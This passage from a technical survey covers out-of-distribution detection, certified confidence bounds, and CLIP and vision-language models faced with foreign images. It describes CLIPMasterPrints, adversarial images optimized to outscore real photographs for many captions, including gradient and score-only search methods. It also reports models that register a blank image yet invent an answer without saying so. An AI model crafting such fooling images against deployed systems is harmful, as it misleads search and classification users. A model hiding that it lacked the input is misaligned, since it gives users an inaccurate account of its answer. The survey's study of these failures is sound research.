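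GOOD needs fairly shallow networks, because the calculated ranges widen with every layer. Meinke and colleagues therefore moved the proof to a separate detector. Their system, ProoD, combines any classifier with a small network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image belongs to the task at all:

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\, p_k^{\text{clf}}(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

Here $p_k^{\text{clf}}$ is the output of the classifier. If the classifier assigns 99 percent probability to "dog" but $q(x)$ is 0.05, the combined confidence with ten classes is about 14 percent. A proof that $q$ stays below 0.1 throughout a ball limits the combined confidence there to 19 percent. The proof does not depend on the classifier, so the classifier can have any depth.

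Meinke and colleagues prove that ProoD also avoids the overconfidence that ordinary ReLU networks show far from the training data. The detector's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU units that feed it never output negative numbers, so large activations can only lower its score.

Each of these proofs limits confidence only within the ball around a particular image. Anyone can calculate the limit for a new None image, but it may be high. For example, a GOOD network for MNIST digits separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0 percent, but its guaranteed AUROC at a radius of 0.3 was only 3.3 percent. An attacker who can submit any image can start from one with a high limit or go beyond the radius. Meinke and colleagues also deliberately leave out altered photographs of listed objects, because making a network robust to them tends to lower its accuracy.

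### What robust detection implies for classification

Many other detectors are meant to catch those altered photographs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to notice that a photograph of a panda has been altered than to recognize the panda despite the alteration.

Call a detector robust at a photograph $x$ with label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within distance $\varepsilon$, either answers $y$ or abstains. Refusing the original photograph counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by refusing everything. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, it works as follows:

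1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it does label, and return that label.

The search must succeed, because $x$ is within the search radius and the detector labels it. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, and the detector's only possible label within that distance is $y$, so the answer is correct. Conversely, a similar argument turns a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$.

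The search is too slow for deep networks to be a practical way to build classifiers, but Tramèr uses it to check claims about detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75 percent robust accuracy for L2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had about 30 percent. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account, and later attacks broke several of them.

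The slowness leaves a gap in the argument, since unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power. He accepts that a claim that a detector is robust could be true, but thinks it deserves the same scrutiny as a claimed breakthrough in classification.

The theorem applies to norm balls and other settings where the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. It also requires each altered image to have a labeled original. Images of verdigris and static have no such original, so there is no label for the search to recover, and the theorem doesn't limit how well a system can reject them. Experiments with GOOD suggest that learning to reject such images can reduce accuracy less than certifying labels does. Using the same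 proof technique to certify labels around CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 2/255 gave a network with 71.2 percent accuracy. GOOD certified low confidence around None images at a slightly larger radius, with 90.1 percent accuracy.

### The cost of a higher threshold

Every method with a threshold lets the user trade coverage for fewer errors on None images. An invented example has 1,000 ordinary photographs and 100 None images. Its first row is close to the result for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the foreign set.

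| Confidence threshold | Ordinary photographs answered | None images accepted | None images as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 950 | 72 | 7% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 45 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 650 | 20 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 400 | 8 | 2% |

Moving from the first row to the second loses 100 ordinary answers and rejects 27 more None images, or about four answers lost per image rejected. The last step loses 250 answers and rejects 12 more None images, or about 21 per image. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a refusal does and how often None images appear. If they were ten times rarer, a threshold of 0.50 would be enough to keep them below 1 percent of all answers.

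Against an attacker, a higher threshold can be almost useless. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, the AUROC on attacked noise was 3.5 percent. If a threshold answers a share $c$ of ordinary photographs and rejects a share $r$ of the noise, every pair of an answered photograph and a rejected noise image counts towards the AUROC, so

$$c \cdot r \le 0.035$$

At 80 percent coverage, the minimum in the bird-or-bicycle contest, the threshold could reject at most 4.4 percent of the attacked noise. Rejecting half of it would reduce coverage to 7 percent or less. The same kind of network, trained with ACET, rejected 99.2 percent of attacked noise at 95 percent coverage but accepted 71.1 percent of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

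## Vision-language models and open label sets

The classifiers in earlier sections have their classes built in. A vision-language model handles text as well as images, so it could in principle label a photograph of verdigris "verdigris". But people often give such a model a list of captions or answers to choose from, and if the image fits none of them, the model can confidently choose a wrong one, as the earlier classifiers can.

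### How CLIP chooses a caption

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million images paired with text. It has two networks. One turns an image $x$ into a vector $g(x)$, and the other turns a caption $c$ into a vector $f(c)$ of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x)^\top f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|}$$

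To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a bird", and picks the caption with the highest score. Changing the classes only requires writing new captions.

A perfect match would score 1, but matching pairs typically score about 0.3 and mismatched pairs about 0.1. To turn such small differences into probabilities, researchers divide the scores by a small temperature $\tau$, often 0.01, before applying a softmax over the list of labels. With that temperature, a label that scores 0.01 higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

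*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) reports CLIP's scores for famous paintings and for an image of random noise. The last column below is calculated from three of the paper's rounded scores, using $\tau = 0.01$.

| Image | "Mona Lisa" | "The Last Supper" | "The Starry Night" | Confidence in "Mona Lisa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
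| The Mona Lisa | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.13 | above 99.9% |
| Random noise | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 87% |

All three scores for the noise are low, but the softmax still gives 87 percent to "Mona Lisa" because it depends only on the differences between scores. The caption "Random noise image" scored 0.28 for the same picture and would get more than 99.9 percent of the probability if it were added to the list. But somebody would have to expect noise to include that caption.

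In a systematic evaluation, *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) also found that vision-language models often misclassify objects missing from the label list, and that simply adding more classes worsened performance.

### Why "none of these" need not win

Adding a fourth caption, "none of these", would not reliably fix this. CLIP encodes each caption separately, so "none of these" gets the same vector whether the other captions name paintings or birds. If it scored 0.15 for the noise, "Mona Lisa" would still score highest. If it scored higher, it might also outscore the correct caption on a difficult photograph.

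Naming the classes, as in "a photo without a dog", avoids this problem, but vision-language models handle negation poorly. Captions on the web mostly describe what is in a picture, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7 percent of the captions in pretraining data contain a negation. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared photographs of dogs with captions saying that a dog or a cat was present or absent. The scores for the four kinds of caption overlapped so much that CLIP could not reliably match the photographs to the true captions. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced a larger benchmark for this weakness. In one of its tasks, models choose between descriptions that differ only in whether they affirm or deny certain elements.

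### One image for many captions

A threshold on the raw score looks like a better test than the softmax, since the noise scored only 0.18 and the real painting 0.32. Freiberger and colleagues show how to defeat it with what they call CLIPMasterPrints, single images that score highly for many unrelated captions. Given a set of captions $C$, they search for the image that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_{c \in C} s(x, c)$$

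Each optimization step improves the image's fit to the caption it currently fits worst. Optimizing the average fit instead could produce an image that fits a few captions very well and the rest badly.

They ran the search in three ways. The first starts from a random image and follows the gradient for 1,000 steps. The second also uses the gradient but starts from an existing picture and changes each pixel value by at most 15 levels out of 255. The third needs only the scores. It searches the latent codes of the Stable Diffusion image generator's decoder and tries about 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds, or more than half a million images.

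The table shows results for two sets of targets: the titles of ten paintings and the names of 25 ImageNet classes. A photograph counts as beaten if the fooling image scores higher than the photograph does for the photograph's own class name.

| Search | Scores for ten titles | Photographs beaten, 25 targeted classes | Photographs beaten, other 975 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from a random image | 0.54 to 0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
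| Gradient, from an existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 | 99.76% | 88.6% |
| Scores only | 0.32 to 0.38 | 97.92% | 74.0% |

The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. The first and third searches produced unrecognizable images, while the second left the original picture visible under odd patterns. Changes of 10 levels or fewer worked poorly. The last column shows that the effect spreads to untargeted captions, and further tests on kinds of dog, vegetable, vehicle and musical instrument suggest that it spreads mainly to related words.

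These images get low confidence under a softmax over the targeted captions. The first image scores almost the same for all ten captions, so with $\tau = 0.01$ its confidence would be about 18 percent, compared with about 78 percent for ordinary noise. A softmax threshold could reject the fooling image and accept the noise, while a raw-score threshold would do the opposite. An attacker who wanted to pass both tests would probably target one caption instead of ten.

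The danger is more direct in image search, which ranks many images against one caption. A single fooling image in the database could rank first for every targeted search term.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the modality gap. CLIP places image vectors and caption vectors in different regions, which keeps the scores of even well-matched pairs near 0.3, so an artificial image can score higher. To reduce the gap, they moved the two groups of vectors towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their averages. The share of photographs that the original artificial image outscored fell from 99.92 to 3.2 percent. But a new image made against the altered model still outscored 63.2 percent, so the change makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

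Two other remedies train on fooling images. One is a separate detector, which recognized images from the second search with 99.01 percent accuracy. Its test images came from the same process as its training images, and nobody tried to generate images that would also fool the detector. The other remedy retrains CLIP to match noise and fooling images to an "off-manifold" label. This lowered the scores of the old fooling images, but new ones scored about as highly as real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had found much the same when they retrained classifiers with an extra class.

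### Detectors that use negative captions

If "Random noise image" can catch noise, a large enough collection of other words might catch most foreign images. This is the idea of NegLabel, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. They take nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large English lexical database, and measure how far each word's vector is from those of the listed classes. The 10,000 most distant words become negative labels. With listed captions $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and negative captions $n_1, \dots, n_M$, the score of an image is

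$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(x, c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(x, c_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s(x, n_j)/\tau}}$$

NegLabel's score is the total share of the softmax that goes to the listed classes, and the detector abstains if the score is too low. Because the score is a sum, an image that matches two listed dog breeds about equally still scores high. NegLabel splits the negative labels into 100 groups and averages the groups' scores, so that one accidental match has less effect on the result.

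Jiang and colleagues use a simplified count to explain why having many negative words helps. Suppose an ordinary photograph matches each negative word with probability 0.010 and a foreign photograph does so with probability 0.012. With 100 words, the expected numbers of matches are 1.0 and 1.2, and chance variation hides the difference. With 10,000 words, they are 100 and 120, while the typical variation is about 10. This assumes that the words match independently, which cannot remain true as more related words join the list.

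Adding negative labels helped only up to a point. With ImageNet-1K as the listed classes, FPR@95 averaged over four sets of foreign photographs was 36.1 percent with 1,000 negative labels, 25.4 percent with 10,000 and 31.7 percent with 50,000. The words added last are closest to the listed classes, so they also match ordinary photographs. This may partly explain why Miller and colleagues found no benefit from adding classes indiscriminately, although their tests were different.

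CLIPN, the method of Wang and colleagues, learns what "no" means instead of collecting other words. It adds a second text network, which starts as a copy of CLIP's own and trains on captions such as "a photo without a dog". For each class $j$, it gives a probability $p_j^{\text{no}}$ that the denial fits the image better than the affirmation. If $p_j$ is the ordinary softmax output, the probability of an extra "unknown" class is

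$$p_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{K} (1 - p_j^{\text{no}})\, p_j$$

CLIPN abstains if this is higher than every $p_j$. For the noise image above, whose largest $p_j$ was 0.87, a "no" probability of 0.9 for all three paintings would make it abstain. With 0.8, the answer would still be "Mona Lisa".

The table gives FPR@95 for CLIP models with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The two papers may have used different trained weights.

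| Score | iNaturalist | SUN (scenes) | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the list | 74.6% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 73.7% |
| Largest raw score | 60.9% | 44.8% | 55.5% | 48.7% |
| CLIPN | 23.9% | 26.2% | 33.5% | 40.8% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% |

The gains are large, but the figures for Places are hard to interpret because more than half of the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected showed an object from the label list. Both methods probably reach such low rates on Places partly by rejecting photographs they should accept.

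Neither method needs the names of the foreign classes, but both make assumptions about them. NegLabel assumes that foreign images match its negative words more often than ordinary images do. This is likely for a plant when the list contains only cars, and FPR@95 in that test was 0.01 percent. It is less likely for close relatives of a listed class, because the selection discards words too similar to the list. "Fur seal", for example, might be dropped because it is close to "sea lion". When the list had 100 ImageNet classes and the foreign images came from a separate set of ten, FPR@95 was 40.2 percent. *NegAS* (2026) has a language model propose the negative labels and applies them to object detection, but it also compares each proposal with the listed names.

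CLIPN relies on a "no" learned from web captions carrying over to the listed classes. Its training treats the negated caption of any other image as true of a given image, so "a photo without a dog" counts as correct for one photograph of a dog when it negates the caption of another. These mistakes probably average out for common objects. Wang and colleagues are unsure whether the method works on medical or satellite images.

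### Questions with no right answer

Newer vision-language models generate answers in sentences. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, a small network converts these into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model generates the answer. The answer can be that the image shows none of the things named in the question, so the label set is open unless the question limits answers to a fixed list.

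Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested whether models use this freedom. They altered questions from an existing multiple-choice benchmark in three ways:

- In 820 questions, they removed the correct option.
- In 919, they replaced all the options with those of an unrelated question.
- In 356, they replaced the image with one that had nothing to do with the question.

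The first kind is closest to the verdigris photograph, since the picture is clear and only its name is missing. A model scored a point only if it answered the original question correctly and declined the altered one, so a model that refused everything scored zero. It had to do both for every rotation of the options.

The researchers first gave the model no hint that it could decline to answer. They then either added the option "None of the above" or told the model to give that answer if all the options were wrong. The table shows the results for questions with the correct option removed. The first column of figures instead shows accuracy on the original questions alone, with a prompt designed to maximize that accuracy.

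| Model | Original questions | No hint | Extra option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM-17B | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 received the same pictures in each condition, so its rise from 0.6 to 38.8 percent cannot come from better vision. Without a hint, it often chose an option even though it had the information to reject them all. But the instruction made CogVLM answer "None of the above" even to most questions that had a correct option. LLaVA-NeXT-34B did worse with the extra option, and Miyai and colleagues suspect that this is because its training data contained no questions for which that option was right.

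Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 40 percent of them unanswerable, raised LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score to 63.8 percent. Learning to reject one kind of unanswerable question helped only partly with other kinds. After training only on questions with missing options, the model rejected 63.8 percent of questions paired with an unrelated image, compared with 95.8 percent after training on such pairs.

These models are from 2024 or earlier. *MMOOC* (2026) tested newer ones on unanswerable visual questions, including questions with false premises. OpenAI's o1 and the Gemma-4 models did relatively well, but the paper describes reliable refusal in open-ended use as "far from solved". The hardest kinds of question differed considerably between yes-or-no and multiple-choice formats. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that even small changes to the option labels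 may alter a model's answer. A single score on "none of the above" questions is therefore a poor measure of whether a model recognizes None images.

### Failing to see and answering anyway

A model may answer wrongly about a None image because it doesn't detect that the listed objects are absent, or because it detects this but still gives the requested kind of answer. Better vision would help only in the first case.

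*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) separated these causes by blanking the images in existing question sets. For each question, it measured whether the model detected that the image was missing, whether its output depended on the image, and whether it answered anyway. The tests covered nine open-weight models and 9,000 model-question pairs.

| Behaviour with a blank image | Share of pairs |
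|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 47.8% |
| Registers the blank, but invents an answer | 28.1% |
| Answers from the wording of the question | 18.6% |
| Does not register the blank | 5.6% |

Perceptual failure accounts for only about a tenth of the cases in which the models did not refuse. In 80 percent of the invented answers, the text gave no sign that the image was blank. The Qwen3-VL models refused in 93 to 98 percent of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72 percent. So these models do not inevitably invent answers, at least when the image is completely blank.

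In a multiple-choice exam, it can be sensible for a model to answer without seeing the image. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese multiple-choice benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro scored 64.01 percent with the visual evidence removed, compared with about 26 percent for guessing. The paper attributes the difference to the model eliminating options and using general knowledge, as human students do. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses a more troubling case, the "mirage", in which a model confidently answers a question about an image that nobody supplied. The paper distinguishes this from inventing objects in a real picture, which older benchmarks such as POPE and CHAIR measure.

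*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested whether models that chose actions from 144 image frames would make the same decisions when the frames were replaced with random noise, a blank frame or only text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B made the same decision as with the real frame 39.6 percent of the time under each replacement. Kimi K3 did so 18.8 percent of the time with noise, but its decisions also differed 79.2 percent of the time when it received an identical frame twice, so the changes are weak evidence that it was responding to the image. SmolVLM, a much smaller model, kept its original decision 90.3 percent of the time with a blank frame but only 9.7 percent of the time with no frame, so the presence of an image evidently mattered more than its content. These figures measure how much decisions depend on the image, not whether a model would decline to answer if it could.

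It is unclear how well fooling images work on the newest vision-language models. The most recent models that Freiberger and colleagues attacked, BLIP (2022) and SigLIP (2023), were both vulnerable. The 2026 results above come from blank frames, ordinary noise and unanswerable questions, and none is a controlled test of images optimized against a current frontier model. Such a test would need a substitute for softmax confidence, because a model that answers in sentences may not report a score for each class. One could ask an open question about the same image many times, accept "I can't tell" as an answer, and count how often the model names the same absent object.
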